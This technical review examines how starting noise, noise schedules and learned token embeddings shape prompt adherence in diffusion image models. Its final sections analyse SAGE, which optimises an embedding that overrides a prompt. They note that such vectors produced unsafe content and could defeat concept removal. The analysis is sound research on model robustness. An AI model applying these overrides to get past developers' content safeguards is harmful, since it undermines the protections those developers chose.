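In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) tested how the seed affects whether images match the prompt. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 480 images from each of five seeds, with prompts for four objects of some kind in various settings, and had a vision-language model count the objects. The seeds gave the right number in 41.0%, 31.9%, 31.0%, 29.0% and 28.3% of images. Differences this large would arise by chance about once in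 8,000 times, but they come almost entirely from the best seed, and the other four are statistically indistinguishable. In a second test, with new kinds of object and 120 images per seed, the best seed gave the right number in 38.3% of images and the worst in 17.5%.

A seed's advantage can carry over to new objects, but it carries over less well to new tasks. Li and colleagues tested 100 seeds separately for each number of objects from two to six and kept the best three for each number. On new objects, these seeds raised accuracy from 43.3% to 62.5% for three objects and from 29.2% to 39.2% for four. They made no clear difference for two, five or six. Even the best seed in the first test got most of its pictures wrong, which suggests the request itself was the main difficulty.

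### Why average scores hide these failures

Other researchers have found that seeds have little effect on scores. *VisualPrompter* (2025) describes their influence on its results as negligible. In its tests over five seeds, Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an average score of 60.9 with a spread of 0.43, and FLUX-dev has an average of 79.7 with a spread of 0.21. In *Images Talk Back* (2026), the total score on GenEval, a benchmark of 553 prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions, has a standard deviation of 0.003 across seeds.

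Averages like these would be steady even if the noise decided everything. Suppose that every GenEval prompt succeeded or failed by the toss of a coin for each new noise. The average over 553 prompts would still have a standard deviation of only 0.02, because failures on some prompts would offset successes on others. (The reported figure is smaller still, as it would be if most prompts nearly always passed or nearly always failed.)

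Steady averages are evidence against the idea that many noises fail under most prompts. If they did, a run that used the same noise for every prompt would sometimes score far below the others.

### Measurements on newer models

Image quality in newer models still depends on the starting noise. *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) shows that the same prompt can give good or bad images depending on the seed, in Stable Diffusion 3.0 as well as 1.4, and lists missing objects among the typical faults.

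To measure how much the noise matters, one needs many noises for each prompt. If a prompt succeeds on a share q of all noises, the chance of at least one success in k draws is

1 − (1 − q)^k

Two models can both succeed half the time for different reasons. In the first, every prompt has a success probability of q = 0.5, so the starting noise determines whether the picture is correct. In the second, half the prompts always succeed and the other half always fail, whatever the noise. A single draw per prompt cannot distinguish the two models. With four draws per prompt, the first gives at least one correct picture for 94% of the prompts, while the second still does so for only 50%.

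Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 398 prompts with at least 32 noises for each. A picture counted as correct only if an object detector and a vision-language model both passed it. A single picture was correct 41.2% of the time, while 16 noises gave at least one correct picture for 75.6% of the prompts. The second figure would also be 41.2% if the noise made no difference, and 99.98% if all prompts were equally hard. The gap between the measured figures implies that, barring errors in judging the pictures, at least 34% of the prompts succeed with some noises and fail with others. On FLUX.1-dev, a single picture was correct 46.0% of the time.

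These figures are not comparable with SAGE's 2.7%. Bhatnagar uses much harder prompts, such as five teddy bears or a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza, and an image fails if a count or colour is wrong. The judges were also strict, and in one check they rejected about a fifth of the pictures that people accepted.

For some prompts, the starting noise is a poor explanation for the mismatch. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium gave no correct picture in 128 attempts for 33 of the 398 prompts. Bhatnagar then extended the search to 1,024 noises for 20 of these and found a correct picture for only 10. Most of the other 10 prompts asked for both a position and unusual colours.

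The number of noises affects how precise such estimates are. *FailureAtlas* used 25 per prompt because using more hardly changed the average success rate (by less than 0.006 on Stable Diffusion 1.5). But for a single prompt with a true success rate of 80%, an estimate from 25 images has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so it could easily come out at 72% or 88%.

The influence of the noise also depends on guidance strength. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, drew 256 noises per prompt for several recent models. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, stronger guidance increased both the number of prompts that succeeded reliably and the number that failed with all 256 noises. Guidance can therefore reduce the influence of the noise without making the prompt succeed. According to *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026),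 some noises produce images that match the prompt even under weak guidance, while others produce images that drift away from it under strong guidance.

Many fast models are trained to imitate a slower model in a few steps, a method called distillation, and their images vary less when the starting noise changes. Wang and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with its fast version, Turbo, on three prompts that both models always got right. For each prompt, the slower model's images differed from one another 2.5 to 3.4 times as much as Turbo's, as measured with CLIP.

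A noise that is bad for one model may also be good for another. Bhatnagar tested the same noises on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and on a version trained further with rewards for matching prompts. Given the same prompt and noise, the trained version succeeded in 51.7% of the cases where the original had failed, and failed in 7.7% of the cases where the original had succeeded. Whether a noise is bad therefore usually depends on the prompt and the model's weights as well as the noise itself.

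A seed number also does not fully determine the picture in practice. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports that the same seed can give different pictures depending on how many the graphics card generates at once. Among the diffusion models, the effect was largest on HiDream-O1 with 8-bit numbers, where average structural similarity fell to 0.686 (1 means identical pictures). For prompts with digits or text, the change could even make the content wrong. Pictures can repeat exactly with the same settings and the same type of card. When Bhatnagar regenerated 128 images on a second A100, every pixel matched.

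## Why does the starting noise carry content of its own?

Starting noise is drawn at random, so every draw has accidental patterns. One corner may have slightly higher values than the rest, or one channel may be slightly positive on average. These patterns can influence what a picture shows only if the network treats some of them as the beginnings of a picture, and something in its training must cause it to do so.

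### Patches that attract objects

Mao, Wang and Aizawa (2023) proposed in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis in Denoising* that starting noise contains small blocks that tend to turn into particular objects. The name comes from a hypothesis about neural networks, which holds that a large network with random weights already contains a small part that would train well on its own. On this account, if a picture lacks the requested cat, the noise had too few blocks that tend to become cats or had them in the wrong places.

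To find such blocks, they cut each 64 × 64 noise into 256 blocks of 4 × 4 positions and ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a single denoising step. They used the cross-attention weights from that step to score each block for each object in the prompt. The prompts named two objects, as in "a dog and a cat", because with only one object nothing competed for the blocks, and the high-scoring ones were merely good for the foreground in general. A block counted as a "winning ticket" for the dog if its dog score, compared with its score for each other object, passed a threshold.

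Mao and colleagues then built new noises by filling a chosen rectangle with winning blocks from many noises and the background with blocks that scored low for every object. The model denoised the result as usual. The prompts and rectangles came from 6,000 captioned photographs, half with one object and half with two. An attempt succeeded if a detector found the right object and the overlap between its box and the rectangle exceeded half of the total area the two covered.

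With ordinary noise, the object landed in the rectangle by chance 12.14% of the time, compared with 21.94% with the constructed noise. For medium-sized objects the rate tripled, from 8.11% to 24.68%. The blocks had come from other noises and other positions, so whatever they carry still has an effect after they are moved. They also work with different wording: dog blocks chosen with the prompt "a dog and a car" also worked for a running dog or a black dog.

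The experiment gives weaker evidence that a block favours a dog over other objects. The success rates combine one-object and two-object prompts, and with one object, any patch that attracts the foreground would succeed, whether or not it favours that object. The filled rectangle also differs statistically from the noise around it, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their arrays are no longer Gaussian.

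Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*. They drew 20,000 noises, generated pictures from each with 25 prompts about five kinds of object, and recorded where the objects appeared. For nearly 10% of the noises, a sports ball appeared in almost the same place under five different prompts. When they cut a 24 × 24 patch from such a noise and pasted it into new ones, an object appeared at that spot in 44.5% of cases. The rate was only 8.5% when they instead used fresh random values with the same mean and variance as the patch, so the arrangement of the values matters.

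The prompt mostly decides which object appears at a given position. Ban and colleagues trained a detector to predict object positions from the noise alone. On a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.333 for predicting position alone and 0.091 when it also had to name the object. They conclude that a patch of noise determines an object's position but not its identity. The detector's low score can't prove that the noise holds no information about the object, but it fits what Mao and colleagues saw with single-object prompts.

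They also call these patches outliers because a statistical test easily distinguished them from random patches, but the test doesn't establish that. It compared groups of 2,000 patches, which is enough to detect a slight shared tendency even if each patch looks ordinary. Artificial patches with a standard deviation of 1.5 attracted objects in 90% of cases, but random sampling won't produce such a patch in practice. A random patch of this size has 2,304 values, so its standard deviation nearly always lies between 0.96 and 1.04.

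A patch can also contradict the prompt. Ban and colleagues asked for objects "on the right side" but used a noise with a strong patch on the left. The object followed the prompt in 35.0% of the pictures and the noise in 32.5%. When the patch was on the right instead, 63.5% of the objects were on the right. They used only one noise for each condition, so the exact percentages mean little. In some of the failures that Mao and colleagues show, winning blocks for a bus or a dog also carried a colour that overrode the one in the prompt.

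### What the features show at the first step

Tumanyan, Geyer and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Features for Text-Driven Image-to-Image Translation*, compared the influence of noise and prompt inside the network. They combined 10 prompts with 10 seeds to make 100 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4. At the first denoising step, they recorded the features (the arrays of numbers passed from layer to layer) in the first half of the network. At every layer they recorded, the features varied more when only the seed changed than when only the prompt changed.

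The prompt seems to influence the finished picture more than the noise does. Tumanyan and colleagues reported that pictures made from the same prompt with different seeds looked more alike than pictures made from the same seed with different prompts, which had no visible properties in common.

The network's task explains the difference. At the first step nearly all of its input is noise, so the right estimate of the noise is almost a copy of the input. The features have to carry the noise through the network to produce that copy, so they would vary strongly with the seed even if the noise had no effect on the content of the picture. The experiment shows that the text has had little effect by the first step, but it doesn't show how much the noise determines the content of the final picture.

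### Training noise that still contains a picture

A more specific explanation starts from a flaw in training. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, pointed out that many models never see pure noise during training, although generation starts from it. Stable Diffusion adds noise at step t with variance

β_t = (√0.00085 · (1 − i) + √0.012 · i)², where i = (t − 1)/999

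The share of the image's variance that remains at the end, ᾱ_T, is the product of the 1,000 factors 1 − β_t. It comes to 0.00466, and its square root is 0.068. The noisiest training input is therefore

x_T = 0.068 · x_0 + 0.998 · ε

At the last noising step, the training image keeps 6.8% of its full strength, about eleven times as much as in the schedule of Ho and colleagues. Some samplers make the mismatch worse by starting before the last step. With 10 steps, the usual DDIM implementation starts at step 901, where training images keep about 12% of their strength.

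An image weighted at 6.8% is too faint to detect in a single value of the latent, but it is detectable in the average over a channel. If an entry of the image's latent equals 1, it shifts the blend by 0.068, while the noise at that entry has a standard deviation of about 1. Each of the latent's four channels has 64 × 64 = 4,096 positions, and the average of that many independent noise values has a standard deviation of only 1/64 ≈ 0.016. If the channel's mean in the image is 1, the average of the blend shifts by 0.068, which is more than four standard deviations. A network can detect such a shift reliably, and training rewards it for doing so because the shift indicates the image's overall brightness and colour.

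When generation begins, the network applies what it has learned to an array with no image in it. The array's channel averages are always close to zero, as they would be for a picture of medium brightness. Lin and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion produces such pictures even for the prompt "Solid black background". Small chance deviations from zero also matter. A typical channel average of 0.016 matches what an image with a channel mean of 0.016/0.068 ≈ 0.23 would leave behind, and the network cannot distinguish the two.

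Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a schedule that ends in pure noise, and the model then made properly black and white backgrounds. They also changed the sampler's starting step, the guidance formula and the quantity that the network predicts. The last change was needed because a network can predict the noise in pure noise by copying its input, which teaches it nothing about images. Because all these changes were made together, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing the leftover signal.

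The arithmetic can be checked against another model, though. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024), a company's report on adapting SDXL, states that the noise had to be somewhere around 136 to 317 times as strong as the image before the model stopped expecting the image's average colour in its input. At the company's standard picture size, a channel has 104 × 152 = 15,808 positions, so the noise average has a standard deviation about 1/126 of that at a single position. An image with a channel mean of 1 then shifts the average by 0.9 standard deviations at the lower noise strength and 0.4 at the higher one. The model therefore stops expecting the average colour at about the strength where the noise would hide this shift. In Stable Diffusion's schedule, the noise is never more than about 15 times as strong as the image.

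The leaked signal is mainly the coarse content of the image. Everaert, Fitsios and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting the Signal-Leak Bias in Diffusion Models*, compared the strength of signal and noise at each spatial frequency. Natural images, unlike Gaussian noise, have most of their power in slow changes across the picture, so the leak is strong at the lowest frequencies and almost absent elsewhere. They also showed that adding a faint trace of a chosen colour to the starting noise deliberately gives pictures that colour, with no further training. The method in *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* relies on the same effect when it makes starting noise by noising a draft picture up to step T.

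The leak explains the patches much less well. Averaged over a square of k × k positions, the noise has a standard deviation of 1/k, so an image value of 1 produces a shift of 0.068k standard deviations. The shift is 4.4 standard deviations for a whole channel, 1.1 for a 16 × 16 square and only 0.27 for one of the 4 × 4 blocks that Mao and colleagues scored. A single block therefore holds hardly any readable leftover signal, though a whole rectangle of similar blocks could hold a readable amount.

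### Models that start from pure noise

If leftover signal were the whole explanation, the noise should lose its influence in models that have none. Many newer models provide this test. They use flow matching, which blends image and noise along a straight line, as *NanoFLUX* (2026) sets out for the FLUX family:

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε

In some models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, nothing of the training image remains at t = 1. *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studied this model by keeping the starting noise, changing only the number of objects in the prompt, and comparing small greyscale versions of the two pictures. For prompts asking for 12 to 30 objects, the correlation was 0.70, compared with 0.10 for the same prompt with new noise. The starting noise still fixes the layout in this model, so the leak of image signal into the noise during training cannot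 be necessary for that.

They also redrew only the finer part of the noise, keeping its lowest-frequency waves, up to eight cycles across the picture. This replaced 98% of the noise's variance, yet the new picture's correlation with the original was 0.74. When they kept only waves of up to two cycles, the correlation fell to 0.40. The composition therefore depends on a small, coarse part of the noise.

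Lin and colleagues' analysis of a model without leftover signal suggests how this can happen. At the first step, the noise gives an ideal network no useful information, so for every starting noise it predicts m_c, the average of all pictures that fit the prompt c. But DDIM then blends this average with the starting noise to make the next array, x_{T−1}.

At step T − 1, the training inputs contained faint images, mostly as slow waves. The array x_{T−1} also contains slow waves, left there by chance in x_T, and the network treats them as evidence about the picture. Its next estimate is a little brighter where the noise happened to be brighter. The sampler mixes that estimate into the following array, which makes the pattern stronger and easier for the network to detect. Within a few steps, a chance pattern in the noise can grow into the image's layout. The leak in older models only lets this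 begin one step earlier and adds the bias towards medium brightness.

The same division between coarse and fine noise appears in SDXL. In *Colorful-Noise*, Cohen, Abramovich and Shamir (2026) split 10 starting noises into low, middle and high frequencies and generated a picture from each of the 1,000 possible combinations, using the prompt "A photo of a colorful bird" every time. The pictures fell into groups mainly according to which noise supplied the low frequencies. Those in the same group shared colours and overall structure, while the high frequencies had little visible effect. When they put the low frequencies of a colour sketch into the noise, the picture took on the sketch's colours and rough structure, but the prompt still determined what the shapes became.

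Fine noise also matters. For prompts asking for 12 to 30 objects, Yue and Vance found that redrawing the noise above eight cycles changed the number of objects about two thirds as much as changing the number in the prompt did. The layout stayed the same. In these studies, "layout" means where the large light and dark areas lie, so a picture can keep its layout while gaining or losing objects.

Some low-frequency patterns also suit a prompt better than others. *A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* (2024) describes a network trained to refine starting noise so that the model needs no guidance. The network adds mostly small, low-frequency components that depend on the prompt and serve as a first layout. Without them, the model often failed to form a coherent layout in the early steps and filled in details in the wrong places.

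### Does each prompt meet only some noises in training?

Tong and colleagues give a different reason why noises and prompts can clash. They argue that training pairs each prompt only with noisy versions of its own images, which occupy a limited part of the noise space. Generation starts from noise drawn from the whole space, so the starting noise is often one that training never paired with that prompt.

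Whether this is true depends on how training chooses the noise. In the usual procedure, as Everaert and colleagues describe it, every training iteration draws fresh noise, which does not depend on the image or its caption. If the schedule ends in pure noise, x_T equals ε, and its distribution is the same for every prompt:

p(x_T | c) = p(x_T)

No prompt then has its own region of the noise space at the starting step. *Immiscible Diffusion* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a drawback of standard training, because spreading each image over the entire noise space makes the network's task harder.

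Leftover signal makes even the noisiest training inputs differ from pure noise, and for a rare caption the difference is large. Suppose a caption belongs to a single training image whose latent has length 128, about the same as a typical noise sample. In Stable Diffusion, the inputs seen with that caption at step T are shifted towards the image by 0.068 × 128 ≈ 8.7, while the random spread in that direction is about 1. Fresh noise has no such shift, so almost no sample of it will fall where the training inputs lay. With the schedule of Ho and colleagues the shift would be only 0.8, and with flow matching it would be zero.

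The effect is much weaker for a common prompt such as "A photo of a cat". The many cat pictures shift the noise in many directions and share only the shift towards their average. If that average had a length of 20, the shared shift would be about 1.4. The argument of Tong and colleagues therefore works best for unusual prompts on older models, where it works because of the leak.

Finite data can't take the place of the leak in this argument. A caption that occurs 50 times in training is paired with at most 50 noises at the last step, but these are a random sample from the whole space, so they don't define a region that generation should stay in. Tong and colleagues describe the training noise as deterministic and specific to each sample, which would make sense if every image kept the same noise throughout training, but the standard procedure draws new noise each time an image is used. Too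 few examples can leave the network with errors that happen to be worse for some noises, but the remedy then is more training on that caption.

The mismatch does arise when training deliberately pairs noises with images. Some flow-matching methods match each image in a batch with a nearby noise to make the paths between them straighter. *The Curse of Conditions* (Cheng and Schwing, 2025) shows that this can cause errors in models that take a condition, such as a class label or a prompt. In its simplest example, the data form two groups of numbers, one on the left and one on the right, and the condition names the group. Matching by distance gives the left group only negative noises and the right group only positive ones. If a user then asks for the left group and draws a positive noise, the result is wrong because that combination never occurred in training. The paper's remedy is to match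 only within a condition, so that training again pairs each condition with the whole range of noises.

A weaker form of the argument applies to standard training. At every noising step before the last, the noisy array contains part of an image, so the arrays that occur with a given prompt are specific to it. If the network makes an error early in generation, the next array may be unlike any it was trained on with that prompt, and errors can build up. Everaert and colleagues discuss this problem as exposure bias. Whatever the reason, which noises succeed depends on the prompt. Tong and colleagues' noise projector, a network that adjusts the noise to suit the prompt, can use this dependence.

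### What a perfect sampler would leave to the noise

Even if training had worked perfectly, with no leak and no errors, the noise would still decide everything the caption leaves open. For any prompt, random noises would produce each kind of picture as often as it appears among the training pictures with that caption.

A simplified case shows why it would decide the layout in particular. If the latents that fit prompt c followed a bell curve with average μ_c and covariance Σ_c, the sampler would turn the noise z into

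x = μ_c + Σ_c^{1/2} · z

The prompt sets the average image, and the noise determines how a particular image differs from it. Slow waves vary much more between images than rapid ones. If a slow wave has a standard deviation of 10 and a rapid one 0.1, a noise value of 0.5 becomes a difference of 5 in the slow wave and 0.05 in the rapid one. The coarse pattern of the noise therefore becomes the light and dark areas of the picture, and the fine pattern almost disappears.

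*Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (2022) proves that for bell curves this map is also the optimal transport map, which turns noises into images while moving them as little as possible. In numerical tests on many other artificial distributions, the two maps differed only negligibly. Real images are far more complicated, but a map that moves noises as little as possible would naturally keep the noises' coarse patterns.

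A perfect sampler would leave out the umbrella exactly as often as the training pictures with that caption do. If 1 in 200 of those pictures showed only a rainy street, 1 in 200 starting noises would produce such a picture. This may explain some of the failures that Liu and colleagues counted, since captions collected from the web do not always match their pictures. Classifier-free guidance should make these omissions rarer, because it favours pictures that are typical of the prompt.

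A real network can also fail on noises that lie between those that give valid images. The sampler's output changes continuously with the noise, so any path from a noise that puts the cat on the left to one that puts it on the right must pass through noises that give something in between. In a perfect sampler, the output would change so sharply between the two positions that almost no random draw would give an in-between image. A network that has learned a smoother mapping produces such images more often, and they can show half a cat, two cats or none.

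## How can one learned token embedding override a whole prompt?

The image network takes the text as input at every denoising step, so a learned vector in the prompt can keep influencing the image whatever the starting noise. Before SAGE, researchers had learned token embeddings for a benign purpose, textual inversion, which teaches a model a new word. These new words sometimes override the rest of the prompt unintentionally, which helps explain how the vectors SAGE designs for that purpose can do so.

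### Teaching a frozen model a new word

Stable Diffusion can draw cats, but it has no word for one particular person's cat. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, showed that three to five pictures are enough to give such a model one. They add a placeholder word, S*, to the vocabulary and freeze both the text encoder and the image network. Only the placeholder's token embedding v changes, and it changes so as to reduce the model's ordinary training loss on the example pictures:

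v* = argmin_v E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c(y, v))‖²

Here x_t is a noisy version of one of the pictures, y is a neutral sentence such as "A photo of S*", and c(y, v) is the text encoding of that sentence with v in the placeholder's position. Initially, v is the embedding of a rough description, such as "cat". After 5,000 updates, which took about two hours, S* works in new sentences, such as "an oil painting of S*".

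The image network can already draw fur, glazed pottery and many other things, so the learned vector only has to select the right combination. It has around a thousand numbers, too few to store the photographs themselves. Gal and colleagues found that one vector reproduced a concept about as well as two or three did, as measured by CLIP. They advise caution with those scores, since CLIP is not very sensitive to shape and the method often gets precise shapes wrong.

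The training loss does not penalize a vector for making the model ignore the rest of the prompt, because the concept is the main subject of every training picture and the training sentences mention almost nothing else that could be pictured. Gal and colleagues suspect a related cause when the model fails to place two learned concepts side by side, namely that each vector was trained only on pictures of a single concept.

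They measured the trade-off with two scores. For likeness, they generated 64 pictures with "A photo of S*" and compared them with the originals. For fidelity to the prompt, they used sentences such as "A photo of S* on the moon" and compared the pictures with the same text minus the placeholder. The closer a vector was to real words, the better its pictures matched the prompt and the less they resembled the concept. Changing the learning rate alone could shift a vector along this trade-off. Human rankings of the pictures, with 600 responses for each question, showed the same pattern.

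Voynov, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *P+*, found a similar effect of training time on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Stopping after 500 updates instead of 5,000 made the pictures match the prompt better and the concept less well. But learning a separate vector for each of the network's 16 cross-attention layers improved both scores, and people preferred the new method's prompt-following in 73% of comparisons.

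They also gave one prompt to the coarse layers, which work at low resolution, and another to the fine layers. The subject came from the coarse layers' prompt and the colour from the fine layers' prompt. With "green lizard" in the coarse layers and "red cube" in the fine layers, the model produced a red lizard, and with the prompts swapped it produced a green cube. A vector that turns a cat into a car therefore has to override the prompt mainly in the coarse layers.

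### How far learned vectors drift from real words

Textual inversion puts no limit on the learned vector, which can end up far from its starting point. In *Cross Initialization for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, Pang, Yin and colleagues (2023) found that for faces on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the learned embedding could be up to 100 times as long as the initial one, and its direction also changed greatly. *Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a learned embedding over 50 times as long as the average embedding of an attribute word. Even when rescaled to equal length, it had little similarity to adjectives that combine well with the concept. Voynov and colleagues estimated how densely real words fill the space around a vector and found that textual inversion always landed in much emptier areas.

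The structure of the text encoder suggests why excessive length could harm obedience to the prompt. CLIP's encoder is a stack of blocks. Each block brings a token's vector h to a standard scale (a step called LayerNorm), computes a change from it and the tokens it can read, and adds the change to the original, unscaled vector:

h_{k+1} = h_k + F_k(LayerNorm(h_k), other tokens)

If the change has length 1 and h has length 0.4, the result is mostly the change, but if h has length 40, the same change can turn h by at most about 1.4 degrees. The surrounding words therefore change the direction of an oversized vector only slowly.

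The length does not increase the vector's effect on the other tokens, though, because LayerNorm rescales the vector before it can influence them. Its effect on them must come from its direction. Pang and colleagues also found that the blocks gradually changed the learned vector's scale and direction, until the encoder's outputs for the learned and initial vectors were similar. Length alone therefore does not fully explain why context has little effect on some learned words.

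*Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) treats the length and direction of a learned token embedding as separate problems. It finds that a token embedding's meaning lies mainly in its direction, both in CLIP and in Gemma, a language model that some newer image models use as their text encoder. It attributes part of the damage to excessive length, but it also shows that the direction of a learned token for a cat moves away from "cat" and "kitten". The proposed method controls both length and direction.

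*Mitigating Semantic Collapse in Generative Personalization with Test-Time Embedding Adjustment* (2025) tracks the same drift during training on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Semantic collapse is the loss of a prompt's other content as the learned word takes over. Its remedy adjusts the trained embedding at generation time, with no further training.

Pang and colleagues instead changed where the search for an embedding starts. They noticed that learned embeddings come to resemble the encoder's output, and that feeding the encoder's output back in as its input gives almost the same picture. So they averaged the embeddings of 691 well-known names, passed the average through the encoder, and started the search from the result. The learned vector then stayed close to its starting point and needed only 320 updates, and the images made with it followed prompts better.

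### From a learned cat to a vector that removes it

Textual inversion trains a vector to reproduce example pictures, and overriding the prompt is a side effect. SAGE searches for overrides directly, by lowering the classifiers' scores for the object that the prompt names.

*Intriguing Properties of Text-guided Diffusion Models* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the SAGE paper, compares a learned vector that produces cars with the word "car". Adding the word to "A photo of a cat" usually gives a picture with both a car and a cat, but adding the vector gives only a car. The vector must therefore suppress the cat as well as introduce the car. There is no reason to expect the word "car" to do this, since photographs of cars often contain other things.

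The paper says that the altered prompt always produces a car, but it doesn't report how often vectors aimed at a chosen object produce that object. In its opening example, 92% of the pictures failed. Its systematic figures come from searches that only had to make the requested object disappear.

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, an average of 86.7% of pictures were spoiled, but this average leaves out failed searches. A search had to spoil more than 80% of pictures to count as successful, so the average had to be above 80%. Counting every failed search as spoiling no pictures gives a minimum across all searches. Since 87.5% of searches succeeded, that minimum is 0.875 × 0.867 ≈ 76%. The same calculation gives 69% for DeepFloyd and 83% for GLIDE, so even the minimum is high on all three models.

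Liu and colleagues call some vectors universal because each one overrides prompts about different objects, even when the prompts are worded differently. The abstract of the published version extends this to "any input prompts", which goes further than the evidence. They tested the vectors systematically across noises but support the claim about prompts only with examples. To produce any class of object, they used longer embeddings, such as three vectors in a row, so a single vector may not be enough for every target. They also produced unsafe content with learned embeddings.

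Real words can override a prompt too. Stable Diffusion 2.1 usually handles "A photo of a cat and fish", but with "A photo of a cat fighting fish", 97% of the pictures contain no cat because the model interprets "fighting fish" as a kind of fish. In another prompt, removing the word "Khasi" reduced failures from 52% to 1%. Liu and colleagues, who put their vector at the end of the prompt, found that models with a CLIP encoder are especially prone to favour the last word.

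Still, a free vector is much more powerful than real words. When SAGE could add only ordinary English, people confirmed that 59.8% of its searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1 succeeded, even though it could add up to ten words and a prompt had to fail in only 10% of pictures instead of 80%. The added text also had to make sense to people, a limit that doesn't apply to a vector. CLIP's vocabulary offers about 49,000 tokens for each position, while a vector with 1,024 adjustable entries can take values between and far beyond those tokens' embeddings.

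### Does the text encoder still see a cat?

CLIP still scores the prompt with the car-producing vector as more similar to the cat prompt (0.742) than to the car prompt (0.546). Liu and colleagues infer from this that such vectors do not change the meaning the language module encodes, which puts the fault in the diffusion process. But they also conclude from the same experiments that the language representation is not robust, which would put at least some of the fault in the text encoder.

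A similarity of 0.742 is a substantial change, since the unaltered prompt would score 1 against itself. It corresponds to an angle of 42 degrees, compared with 57 degrees to the car prompt. The car example also stays closer to the original prompt than average, as successful vectors had an average similarity of 0.698 on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.677 on GLIDE.

Interpreting these numbers requires the similarity between the two plain prompts, "A photo of a cat" and "A photo of a car", which Liu and colleagues do not report. If it is around 0.7, the vector has moved CLIP's summary about as far as replacing the word would. The score for "A photo of a cat car" would also help, because that prompt contains every word of the original and so might, too, stay closer to the cat prompt, even without an attack.

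Alternatively, the score may measure the wrong thing, since it covers only CLIP's end-of-sequence summary, not the whole text encoding. SAGE's targeted search rewards a picture of a car, so it can succeed by changing any part of the encoding that affects the picture, and the summary may move in some other direction.

Video models show the opposite mismatch, in which a large shift in a prompt's encoding can leave the output nearly intact. *T2VAttack* (Li, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks designed only to push the encoding away from the original do little damage to the resulting video. Since a prompt that CLIP places near "cat" can also produce a car, similarity between texts is weak evidence about what a model will generate, and SAGE's scores cannot rule out the text encoder as a cause of the failure.

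Liu and colleagues may still be partly right about the diffusion process, for a reason that does not depend on the scores. With a CLIP encoder, a vector placed after "cat" leaves the output for "cat" unchanged, whether it enters before the encoder or after it. The image network thus receives exactly the same "cat" vector as usual and draws no cat. The information has survived the text encoder, and the network gives more influence to something else. (This argument fails for DeepFloyd's T5 encoder if the vector enters before it.)

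Attention weights alone would not reveal what that something else is. As Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) explain in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, the text encoder mixes the signals of different tokens before cross-attention reads them. Their alternative measures a token's influence by replacing its embedding with random ones from the vocabulary and recording how much the noise estimate changes:

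influence of token n = E ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, c_n)‖²

Here c_n is the text encoding after the replacement. The sum runs over the latent's channels at each position, so the result maps where in the picture the token matters. Applying this map to SAGE's prompts could show whether "cat" loses its influence everywhere or only where the car appears.

### Does the vector enter before or after the encoder?

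The description of the method suggests that the learned embedding comes after the text encoder. Liu and colleagues define their "token embedding" as the encoder's output for the prompt, say that it conditions every denoising step, and then optimise the part belonging to the extra token. The vector's size doesn't settle the question, because token embeddings and encoder outputs both have 1,024 entries in Stable Diffusion 2.1, as Pang and colleagues note.

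The reported CLIP scores suggest instead that the vector enters before the text encoder. If it entered afterward, the end-of-sequence output, which CLIP normally uses to summarize the prompt, would be the same with and without the vector, and the similarity would be exactly 1 instead of 0.742. Liu and colleagues could have computed the score differently, for example by averaging all the outputs. They probably did something unusual for GLIDE at least, because GLIDE has its own text encoder and a vector learned for that encoder would be meaningless in CLIP's.

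The search settings also favour a vector that enters before the encoder. With 250 updates of at most 0.001 and a random factor that averages 0.5, a typical entry can reach only about 0.125, even if every update goes in the same direction. That gives the whole vector a length of about 0.125 × √1,024 = 4. The encoder's output has just passed through a LayerNorm, so its entries are typically about 1 in size and its length is about 32. If that is about 100 times the length of an ordinary token embedding, as in the most extreme cases Pang and colleagues saw, a real word's embedding has a length of about 0.3.

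So SAGE's vector could be more than ten times as long as a real word's embedding but only about an eighth as long as an ordinary encoder output. If inserted before the encoder, it would be far outside the normal range, like the vectors from textual inversion. If inserted after the encoder, it would have to outweigh 76 longer vectors in cross-attention. If the others all score 0 at some image position, it needs a score of ln(9 × 76) ≈ 6.5 to get 90% of the weight there. Its score is proportional to its length, so a short vector makes a high score harder to reach, though a search can compensate by finding a good direction.

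None of this settles the question. A vector that enters before CLIP's encoder can change 71 of the 77 outputs without receiving any attention itself, whereas one that enters after the encoder can act only through its own position. Pang and colleagues warn against optimising the encoder's output in textual inversion because the new concept then cannot interact with the other words, so it combines poorly with them. That isolation might be an advantage for someone who wants to override those words.

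### Who could supply such a vector?

Computing an overriding vector with SAGE requires gradients through the image network, and therefore the model's weights, while using the vector requires software that accepts vectors as well as text. Anyone who runs an open model has both, but gains little by turning a cat into a car, since the model would draw a car on request. Overriding the prompt matters more for models whose developers have tried to remove a concept.

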